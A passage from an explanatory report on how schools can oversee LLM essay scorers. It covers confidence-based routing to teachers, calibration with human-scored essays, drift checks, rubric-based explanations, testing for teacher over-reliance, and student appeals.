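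Predicting a grade from eight facts isn't much like reading an essay, so the result may not apply to essay scoring. Having the teacher score first also leaves a record of the teacher's independent judgment, so a school can send essays for a second reading when the teacher and the machine disagree. However, the machine then no longer saves the teacher much time.

An automated grader can also be used to check the teacher's grading. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) explores this use by comparing the instructor's grades with GPT's on 70 handwritten exams. It cites earlier evidence that people grade inconsistently when they mark many tests without a break. The AI Act may treat such a tool as lower-risk if it only flags departures from a teacher's usual grading pattern after the teacher has graded.

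Xiao and colleagues' system agreed better with official scores when its confidence was high. On low-confidence essays, the experienced teachers reached a QWK of 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the trainees and 0.55 for the AI. Sending these essays to teachers therefore seems worthwhile if the teachers are experienced.

A scorer can be confident in a wrong score, for example on a padded essay, so checking only low-confidence scores would miss some errors. Schools could also send essays to a human if they are very short, off topic, or unlike the essays used in training. Very short essays need particular attention because Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that LLMs tend to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters do.

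Checking the scorer before teachers use it can catch errors that affect nearly every essay, which are hard to find by reviewing essays one at a time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two LLMs that agreed equally well with human rankings of essays gave scores up to 219 points apart out of 1,000. A SHAP explanation wouldn't reveal that a scorer was uniformly harsh, because taking a point off every essay would lower the base value by a point and leave the attributions unchanged.

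The paper recommends adjusting the scorer with 30 to 100 human-scored essays, which removed most of the error that such an adjustment could remove. It also recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays, because an update to one model shifted scores by as much as 13% of the scale. A check with only 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in the study. Averaging several scores from the same LLM for each essay made scores more stable but no more accurate.

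This procedure is cheap and has more direct evidence behind it than any that depends on individual teachers noticing errors. It can't find an error that affects only one unusual essay, so schools would still need some individual review.

Explanations that follow the rubric are promising because teachers can easily check a claim such as "the essay doesn't explain who pays the tax" against the text. Lu and colleagues' trial supports rubric-based suggestions for feedback, and Kim and colleagues' AnalyticScore shows how a teacher could correct one judgment and get a new score. Neither study tested whether teachers catch more wrong scores with such explanations.

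Schools could test whether explanations help by adding a few essays with deliberately wrong scores to those that teachers review, then counting how many the teachers correct with and without explanations. This would directly measure over-reliance on the automated scores. Including correctly scored essays would show whether teachers had simply started rejecting more scores of every kind. Schools would need to remove the wrong scores before students saw them.

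Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, told Monash University that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. The team is developing a training program for teachers based on this idea, but there are no results yet to show that it works.

Students can appeal, and appeals do correct scores. In Texas, about one in five human rescores that schools requested in spring 2026 raised the score. But students have little reason to appeal a score that is too high, so appeals mainly correct scores that are too low. Appeals also depend on someone noticing the problem and knowing how to object, which may favor students with more support.

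An explanation could help a student decide whether to appeal, especially if it reveals a plainly wrong rubric judgment. The person who hears the appeal should read the essay before seeing the machine's score or its explanation. The Greek teachers corrected overly harsh scores less fully when they thought the scores came from AI, and a reviewer who starts from the disputed score could do the same.
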